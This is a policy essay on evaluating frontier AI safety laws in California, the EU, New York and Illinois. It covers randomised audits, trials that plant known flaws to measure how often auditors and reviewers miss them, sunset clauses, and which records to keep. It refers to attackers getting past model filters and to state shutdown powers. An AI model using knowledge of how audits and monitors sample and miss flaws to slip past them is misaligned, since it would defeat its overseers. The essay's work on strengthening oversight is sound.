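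More models will cross these lines in the next few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. But by then a model near 10^26 may be far behind the frontier, so we would learn little about the most dangerous models from the comparison. California may also move its line, since it must review its definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

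### How much can six developers show?

Suppose a law covers two of six developers, and an evaluator measures what share of known filter bypasses each developer closes on time. The covered developers score 95% and 93%, and the others score 90%, 88%, 85% and 80%. For each of the 15 possible pairs of developers, an exact permutation test calculates the difference between the pair's average score and the average of the other four. It then counts how many of these differences are at least as large as the real one.

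In this example only the real pair qualifies, so the p-value is 1/15, or 0.067. That is the lowest value the test can produce when the law covers two of six developers, so the evaluator could not reach the usual 5% significance level even if the law worked perfectly. If the law covered three of the six, there would be 20 possible assignments and the lowest p-value would be exactly 0.05.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, ran a test of this kind on developers' safety frameworks, comparing successive versions and checking whether the company's own account of a revision identified each important change and its direction. Across eight revisions, the accounts failed to do so for 252 of 392 changes (64%). The share was 70% when the company described the revision in prose and 61% when it published an itemised list.

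Three revisions had prose accounts and five had itemised ones, which gives 56 possible assignments, and the p-value was 0.13. A test that treated all 392 changes as independent gave 0.10, but changes in the same revision are not independent, so it overstated the precision. For this comparison, the 392 changes provided little more information than eight independent observations would. Zhu also found that 60% of changes were unidentified in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it, and rightly drew no conclusion about the law's effect.

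A permutation test also assumes that every assignment was equally likely. This assumption is false for SB 53, which deliberately places heavier duties on the largest companies. Those companies may have bigger safety teams regardless of the law, so even a tiny p-value would not show that the law caused the difference.

Random assignment solves this problem, and six developers can provide more evidence if each serves as its own comparison. Suppose a regulator tosses a coin for each developer to decide which of two quarters will include a surprise audit. There are 2^6, or 64, possible schedules. If all six developers do better in the quarter with the audit, the p-value is 1/64, or 0.016. The main weakness is that improvements from an audit in the first quarter may last into the second, which would make the audit look less effective than it was.

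### What happened when regulators used lotteries

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different system on about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent engineers recheck 20% of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

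Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. The researchers made all the changes at once, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the lottery, the central fund and the rechecks.

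A second, less successful experiment in Gujarat doubled government inspections from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), by the same team, reports preliminary results in which the extra inspections led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. An evaluator who counted only citations would have called them a success. The researchers suggest that inspections had a weak effect because any penalty was still several steps away.

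American workplace inspections provide larger samples. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and injury costs fell by 26%. But the researchers didn't have the list inspectors had drawn the workplaces from, so they constructed their own comparison group. The US Department of Labor's review therefore rates the study's causal evidence as only moderate.

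The same researchers later studied a true lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to choose which of 13,251 hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries, a result that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and it inspected 24% of the others within the next three years, so the two groups differed less than the lottery intended. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

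A sample of 13,000 workplaces is barely large enough to detect an effect on injuries, so randomly assigning audits among AI developers will not detect an effect on catastrophes. AI regulators should measure an outcome that is more frequent and more directly affected by audits, such as whether a developer fixes a serious flaw before release.

### What AI regulators could randomise

Audit depth is the most obvious thing to randomize. At the pace of 2026, five large developers together make about 40 launches a year. A regulator could give every launch a standard review and randomly choose half to also get a deep audit. Suppose developers fix a serious flaw before 10 of the 20 launches with a deep audit and before 4 of the other 20. The difference is large, but the p-value is about 0.10. If the same shares held for a second year, the p-value for both years combined would be about 0.01.

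A trial that randomly assigns deep audits might understate their effect, because developers will probably apply what they learn from an audit to their other models too. Some may also object that leaving safety to chance is unethical. A regulator can largely meet this objection by always auditing the most worrying models in depth and drawing lots only among the rest. Drawing lots is easiest to defend when there are too few qualified auditors to examine every launch closely.

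Assigning reviewers randomly is less controversial, because every developer still gets a review. Suppose strict reviewers demand changes to 60% of safety cases and lenient ones to 30%. The evaluator can then compare how well models' safeguards later hold up against attackers, depending on whether a strict or lenient reviewer assessed them. This comparison would show whether stricter review improves safeguards or only produces more paperwork.

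Regulators could also test different incident report forms. California's law requires only a short description of an incident, while the EU's Code asks for an analysis of its root causes and the chain of events, according to Kodama and Chen. An agency could randomly assign each incident a short or long form, then check how late the reports arrive and how often an outside engineer can tell from them which safeguard failed. There may be enough incidents for this test, given how many California alleges at OpenAI alone.

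Illinois will have the best opportunity to copy the Gujarat audit experiment when annual audits begin in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that auditors must be free from financial conflicts, but each developer hires its own. The state could assign auditors randomly and have a second team recheck a random 20% of their findings, though this would probably require a change in the law. If six auditors each examined 30 internal controls, the second team would recheck 36 of the 180. That would be enough to expose widespread false reporting, but not to measure a small error rate precisely.

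### Planting known flaws

Evaluators can plant flaws to measure how often reviewers miss problems. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it.

For AI, an independent team could write realistic safety cases and hide 20 serious flaws in them. One case might omit a platform on which the filters are off, as Anthropic's February report did. Another might rely on a test that didn't draw out the model's full abilities. The team could also switch off one safeguard in a copy of a real system and ask auditors to examine it. Some cases should contain no planted flaws, so reviewers can't score well by objecting to everything.

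If reviewers find 14 of the 20 flaws, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. If they find 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%. An evaluator can use these rates to interpret a real review. Suppose a safety case has a 50% chance of containing one serious flaw, and the reviewers find nothing. With a detection rate of 70%, the chance of a flaw falls to 23%. It would be 35% at the lower end of the wider interval and 11% at the upper end.

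Planted-flaw trials are cheap and need little cooperation from developers, at least for the written cases. Researchers can also use them to compare methods, for instance by randomly giving some reviewers access to a company's internal records and others only its report. But somebody has to think of each flaw, so reviewers will probably do worse on dangers nobody has imagined. Reviewers who suspect a trial may also work harder than usual, so the planted cases should be mixed in with their ordinary work.

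### Forecasts that depend on a rule

Before a rule takes effect, forecasters can publish two predictions, one for a world with the rule and one for a world without it. This prevents them from adjusting their expectations afterwards, but only one of the two predictions can be tested.

Even perfectly accurate forecasts can mislead about cause, because legislatures tend to act when danger is rising. In an invented example, dangerous and quiet years are equally likely. The chance of a major incident without a law is 40% in a dangerous year and 10% in a quiet one, and a law cuts either figure by a quarter. Legislators pass the law in 80% of dangerous years and 20% of quiet ones. The chance of a major incident is then:

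- With the law: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 7.5% = 25.5%
- Without the law: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

Treating the difference as the law's effect would make a useful law look harmful. Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose a lottery decides which launches get a deep audit, and forecasters predict how many flaws developers will fix with and without one. Both predictions can then be scored, and the difference between them is the forecasters' estimate of the audit's effect.

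Forecasts without such a condition are still useful for checking how well people understand the field. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Anyone can soon compare these projections with Epoch's count, though secrecy about training computation will make that count uncertain.

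### Why drug approval is a poor model

Drug regulators already combine registered plans, random assignment and a power to refuse approval, so people often suggest a similar agency for AI. Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI meets few of the conditions that make drug approval work.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed product | A molecule stays the same after approval | Developers and users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools |
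| Known harms | Researchers know how to measure liver damage, for example | Some of the worst harms may be ones nobody has imagined |
| Large samples | Harms are common enough in trials to estimate their frequency | No catastrophe is on record |
| Visible testing | The regulator knows which trials a company is running | Developers can run tests that no outsider hears about |

Oversight is imperfect even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines that American regulators approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

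A more basic problem with the comparison is that a drug trial shows whether a drug works, not whether the law requiring the trial saves lives. An AI agency could still borrow random assignment and published plans from medicine without copying the approval system.

American drug regulation took decades to reach its present form. In 1906 the government gained powers over drugs already on sale. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could also develop through experiments, but they warn that there may not be time to learn from mistakes when the risks are most severe.

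### Which designs are worth trying?

The table ranks the designs by how well they can establish cause and effect. It leaves out exact permutation tests because evaluators can use them to analyse several of these designs.

| Rank | Design | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomising parts of a regime | Whether an audit, reviewer or form changes developers' conduct | Few launches, and lessons that spread between models |
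| 2 | Planting known flaws | How often reviewers miss problems, and which methods miss fewer | Covers only flaws that somebody imagined |
| 3 | Comparing places or dates | Effects of local duties, such as whistleblower protection | Developers adopt one practice everywhere |
| 4 | Comparing companies near a threshold | Whether developers avoid the rule, and perhaps later its effect on mid-sized models | Few models near the line, and secret computation figures |
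| 5 | Conditional forecasts | What experts expected before the rule | Mostly opinion, unless a lottery decides which condition applies |

Even the best of these designs tests only part of a regime, and no feasible experiment can directly measure the regime's effect on catastrophe. But testing a part can still show that it doesn't work as intended. If deep audits never lead a developer to change anything, for example, they can't reduce risk by improving its safeguards. These experiments can also help legislators choose between particular kinds of audit and report.

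Showing that one part of a regime works is weaker evidence than showing that the whole regime works, but it replaces some of the guesses in an estimate of the whole regime's effect. Suppose reviewers find 70% of serious flaws and developers fix 80% of those, so the regime removes 56% of the flaws. If such flaws account for between 10% and 50% of the risk of catastrophe, and removing a share of the flaws removes the same share of that risk, total risk falls by between 6% and 28%. The range is still wide, but almost all the uncertainty is now about how much of the risk the flaws account for.

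The calculation also assumes that the regime does no harm elsewhere, but deep audits might take engineers away from strengthening the filters. OSHA's evaluators checked whether inspections had reduced workplaces' sales or employment, and found no significant effect. An AI trial should likewise record what developers stopped doing to make time for the audit.

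## What reviews, reports and expiry dates do AI laws contain?

Most frontier AI laws require officials or auditors to report regularly, but few of these reports will show whether a law has reduced risk. They will mostly count incidents, check definitions or describe enforcement. Britain has reviewed its offshore safety case rules under a similar duty, and its reviewers relied mainly on the opinions of companies, workers and inspectors.

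| Provision | What it requires | When | Could the result show whether the law works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Anonymised totals from California's emergency office | Yearly from January 2027 | No, because the totals have no measure of exposure |
| SB 53, whistleblowers | Anonymised totals from the attorney general | Yearly from January 2027 | No, because a rise could be good or bad news |
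| SB 53, definitions | Recommendations from the Department of Technology | Yearly, first by 1 January 2027 | No, it concerns only which models and companies the law covers |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | The European Commission's evaluation of the whole Act | By August 2029, then every four years | Perhaps, if the Commission chooses to measure risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Monitoring of whether signatories meet the code's objectives | Regularly, with no fixed date | Perhaps, if signatories report comparable results |
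| New York's RAISE Act | Reports from a new oversight office | Yearly | Depends on the data that the office collects |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent audit of each large developer | Yearly from 2028 | Partly, if auditors test the safeguards |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a federal bill) | Expiry of a testing programme unless Congress renews it | Seven years after enactment | Only if somebody collects evidence before the deadline |

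### California's three yearly reports

SB 53 has no expiry date. All three of its yearly reports go to the legislature, and the two on incidents and whistleblowers also go to the governor, according to AGORA's copy of the law.

The Office of Emergency Services reports on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its last report. Suppose it counts three incidents one year and six the next. If nothing had changed, chance alone would split nine incidents at least this unevenly about half the time. The total also comes without any measure of exposure, such as the number of agent tasks. Because the office counts incidents by when it reviewed them, a backlog could move some from one year's total to the next.

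The total will leave out many worrying events. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September, cites several apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons using AI products. If such an attempt harms nobody, it probably doesn't count as a critical safety incident, just as the Hugging Face hack didn't.

The total could also fall if developers send their reports elsewhere. The emergency office may let them follow an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead of California's, and that rule need not require them to report to the state. If five developers had equal numbers of incidents and three switched to the federal rule, California's count could drop by 60% while the true number stayed the same.

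The whistleblower report is just as hard to interpret. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might leave out a concern from an engineer on an unrelated team. A rise from two concerns to eight could mean that companies were behaving worse, or that more staff had heard of the law and trusted it.

The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider, among other things, whether companies can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. These reviews should help keep the law covering the right companies as training methods change. But the department doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the trouble in 2026.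 SB 53 also doesn't require the legislature to act on any of the three reports.

California will hold better evidence than the law requires it to publish. The yearly reports don't have to cover the confidential summaries that large developers send the state about their internal use of models. The attorney general and the emergency office may pass individual incident reports to the legislature, so legislators could commission a confidential evaluation. Ziosi and co-authors argue that California's early choices, including how officials sort information about incidents, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

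### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU AI Act has a much longer schedule. Under Article 112, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission considers every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028 it must evaluate the AI Office and report on whether to extend the high-risk categories and transparency duties, and on how to improve supervision. By August 2029 it must evaluate the whole Act and propose amendments where appropriate.

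The 2028 report on supervision must pay particular attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, the technical standards that support the Act, and the number of companies entering the market. These topics concern enforcement and competition, and the Commission could report good results on all of them while frontier models became more dangerous. It will also have little to report about the duties for high-risk systems, because those duties were postponed.

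The 2029 evaluation comes four years after the duties for general-purpose models began. If models keep holding the top score on Epoch AI's capability index for less than eight weeks on average, more than 25 will have held it in those four years.

The Code of Practice could produce better evidence. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, must regularly evaluate whether signatories achieve the code's objectives. The AI Office must also aim to have signatories report on the results of their measures, using key performance indicators where appropriate. For example, if every signatory reported the share of skilled attacks that got past its filters, evaluators could track it from year to year. But the article doesn't specify the indicators or set a date for revising the code.

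New York's RAISE Act places its oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will assess large developers and issue yearly reports. If it also obtains figures on how much people use each model, its incident counts will be far easier to interpret than California's.

Illinois will depend mainly on its yearly audits. An audit can show whether a company followed its own framework. If the auditors test the safeguards directly, it can also show how well those safeguards work. But if auditors use different methods, nobody will be able to compare results across developers or years.

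### What Britain's offshore reviews found

Britain requires regulators to review many regulations at least every five years. Reviewers must ask whether a regulation has achieved its objectives, whether those objectives still make sense, and whether less regulation could achieve them. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020) reviewed the current offshore safety case rules, which replaced earlier versions in 2015, found them fit for purpose and recommended keeping them.

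HSE officials had decided that a medium level of evidence was proportionate, so they used surveys, workshops and interviews. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations* (Burger, 2019) reports that 20 of the 21 people who answered this question in the industry survey agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control the hazards of major accidents. Twelve of 14 workers' safety representatives and 13 of 14 of HSE's own inspectors also agreed.

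The industry survey drew 27 full or partial responses. Nineteen came from companies the regulations covered, including two from the same company, so only 18 of the 72 covered companies replied. HSE then held workshops with 16 people from the industry and seven inspectors, and interviewed six companies and eight inspectors.

A higher response rate would not have fixed the review's main weakness. Burger's plan for the review sets the right question, whether the risks of major accidents had fallen, but the answer is based on whether people thought safety cases were the best way to control those risks. An inspector could sincerely think so even if the risks had risen since 2015, perhaps because the platforms were getting older.

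The main review contains no accident or leak rates, although HSE collects reports of leaks. HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report* (2026) gives details of every leak that companies have to report. Leak rates could have shown whether leaks were becoming more or less common, although the Aberdeen economists' study of leaks made clear that they would not have shown what caused a change in risk.

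HSE had reasons for a modest review. The 2015 regulations mostly added European requirements to an existing regime that the industry liked, and Britain had little freedom to change them while it was bound by EU law. HSE also thought it was too soon to judge the lasting effects. Companies had one to four years' experience of the new rules, and HSE believed they would need at least five to provide meaningful data.

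It therefore left the lasting effects to the next review. The official record of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) dates that second review to July 2025, ten years after the regulations took effect. Such a schedule makes sense for oil platforms but is too slow for frontier models, which don't last as long.

The first review was more useful on practical problems. Some safety cases had grown to more than 1,000 pages, which discouraged workers from reading them. Companies saw little value in a new corporate policy document that European law required. Switching to the new rules had cost the industry about £43 million, compared with the roughly £66 million estimated beforehand.

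HSE also reported that a new power had been used once. If the safety regulator finds that an operator can no longer meet its safety duties, it must tell the licensing authority, which must then end the operator's appointment. That case is better evidence that the rules changed something than the large majorities in the surveys.

A second review had even less evidence to draw on. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2020) covers an older set of rules that by then applied only to waters such as estuaries. Nobody was producing oil or gas there, so no company had to follow the rules. HSE still concluded that they had met their original objectives, and recommended keeping them in case drilling started.

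That review's strongest evidence is about paperwork. Over a platform's typical 25-year life, an operator might have to make six safety case submissions under the 2005 rules, compared with 16 under the 1992 rules. HSE reasoned that this freed its staff to do more inspections, but its main report doesn't give the number of extra inspections.

The same thing could easily happen in a review of an AI law. Asking five developers, their auditors and the regulator whether the law works would take little effort, and they might all say yes. Developers may prefer a familiar law to a stricter replacement, auditors earn money from the law, and the regulator would be judging its own work.

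### Should AI laws expire?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, which would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI and end it after seven years unless Congress acted. The bill has not become law, and Newsom still complained of "inaction by Congress" in his order a year later. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will lapse with the current session and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

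The case for a sunset clause is that it forces legislators to decide whether to renew the law. Without one, an outdated test could stay in the law for decades because nobody finds time to repeal it. A deadline also gives legislators a reason to ask for new evidence and some bargaining power to get it.

The expiry dates in the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, were a partial success. They prompted an evaluation, but it came too late to inform Congress's decision on renewal. Sixteen of the Act's surveillance provisions were due to expire. When Congress renewed them in 2006, it made 14 permanent and ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit how the FBI used some of its powers. In 2007 the inspector general reported serious misuse of letters demanding private records.

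A law can require a study as well as an expiry date, but the study may be inconclusive. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons, which ran from 1994 to 2004, had both. Shortly before it expired, Christopher Koper and colleagues reported to the Justice Department that the effects of renewing it would probably be small, and perhaps too small to measure reliably. Ten years were not enough to settle the question even though gun crime is common, so seven years would settle much less about AI catastrophes, which are rare or unprecedented.

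American states have tested sunset laws most widely. Colorado passed the first general one in 1976. It required state agencies to close unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them, and about three dozen states eventually adopted something similar. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that about a dozen of these states had since repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a lot of time and money, and relatively few agencies closed. Expiry dates can lead to evaluations, but legislatures often become unwilling to keep funding them.

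Sunset clauses also invite lobbying, because each deadline gives companies another chance to weaken a law. They can discourage investment too. Suppose a monitoring system costs $12 million and saves a developer $4 million a year compared with doing the required checks by hand, so it pays for itself in three years. If the law expires in two, the developer will build the system only if it expects the legislature to renew the law or wants the system anyway.

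For rules against catastrophe, the most serious danger is that a law expires during a period without catastrophes. In the earlier example, the yearly risk is 2% and a good law halves it. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 90% if the law is useless and 95% if it works. In either case, legislators would probably reach the deadline with no catastrophe on record, and opponents could argue that the law was unnecessary.

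A law can lapse even when it has broad support. From 2007 the United States required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists who might steal or release dangerous substances. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but the Senate did not pass the bill and its authority expired. The government could no longer require inspections, so it lost much of its evidence about how well the plants were protected.

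A better AI law would let detailed technical requirements expire but make the duty to collect data permanent, because particular tests become outdated within months and evaluators need years of records. An independent evaluation should also be due perhaps a year before the expiry date, so that legislators can read it before they vote.

### What reopened California's law in 2026

Newsom did not wait for SB 53's first scheduled reports. On 18 September 2026, after a summer of incidents, he ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. California's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations two months later, after consulting the emergency office and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals:

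- The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Independent organisations would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Developers would have to report safety incidents more widely.
- Developers would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) calls this power a kill switch.
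- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

If adopted, these recommendations would end SB 53's reliance on standards that companies write for themselves. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what becomes law.

The incidents exposed a gap that no planned review was meant to look for. The Department of Technology could use its yearly report to propose a better threshold for computing power, but the report's required subject is too narrow to produce a list like this one.

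An incident is good evidence of such a gap, but we can learn little from it about how well a law works where it does apply. The Hugging Face hack, for example, is not evidence of whether SB 53 had made developers test their models more carefully before release. The November proposals may well be sensible, but the incidents behind them don't measure SB 53's effects.

Rapid reform also makes evaluation harder. If state standards replaced company frameworks in January 2028, the original SB 53 would have been in force for only two years. Evaluators could still compare the old system with the new one if developers recorded the same data under both. Some of the proposals could help. Independent testing throughout development would give evaluators results they now rarely see, and regular shutdown drills would show how long each developer takes to stop its models.

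### What a law should collect from its first day

Legislators can make a law much easier to evaluate by deciding at the start which records developers and regulators must keep.

| What to record | What evaluators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Agent tasks and hours of internet access, grouped by how much damage an agent could do | Whether incidents have become less frequent for a given amount of risky use |
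| Every incident and near miss, with the dates when it happened, when the developer found it and when the state heard | Whether a change comes from failures, detection or reporting |
| Attempts and successes in independent attacks on the safeguards of released models | Whether the models have become harder to misuse |
| Planned release dates and safeguards, sealed before a required test | Whether the test changed the decision |
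| Every version of each framework, with the redacted passages | Whether a company has weakened its promises |
| Objections from regulators and auditors, and what the developer changed in response | Whether oversight led to improvements |
| Staff time, spending and release delays that the law caused | What the improvements cost |
| The same measures from developers outside the law, where they agree | Whether conduct also changed without the law |

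If legislators change the definition of an incident, the regulator should count incidents under both the old and new versions for at least a year.

A legislature could require record-keeping from the day a law passes and new safeguards a year later, which would give evaluators a year of data from before the safeguards were required. Illinois partly does this, because its disclosure duties start a year before its duties on frameworks and audits. However, developers may already be changing their conduct to prepare for the later duties.

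Records also have to be kept until evaluators use them. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, so an evaluator in 2032 might find that passages redacted in early 2026 no longer exist. A safer rule would require every record to be kept until it had been used in at least two full evaluations.

An evaluator independent of the regulator must also be able to see the records. A law could give the evaluator confidential access, since they would otherwise have only anonymised totals or surveys. It could also require a public report every two years and set a deadline for the government to respond, because officials could otherwise ignore a critical report.

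Suppose the hypothetical law on testing for biological weapons came with all these records. In the year before it took effect, independent attackers got past developers' filters in 80 of 200 attempts (40%). Two years later, they succeeded in 30 of 200 comparable attempts (15%). The sealed plans for 40 releases also showed that the required test had led developers to strengthen the filter before eight of them. An evaluator could conclude that the models had become harder to misuse and that the law had directly changed a fifth of the releases. If the law had required only a yearly count of incidents, and that count had stayed at zero, the evaluator could not have reached either conclusion.
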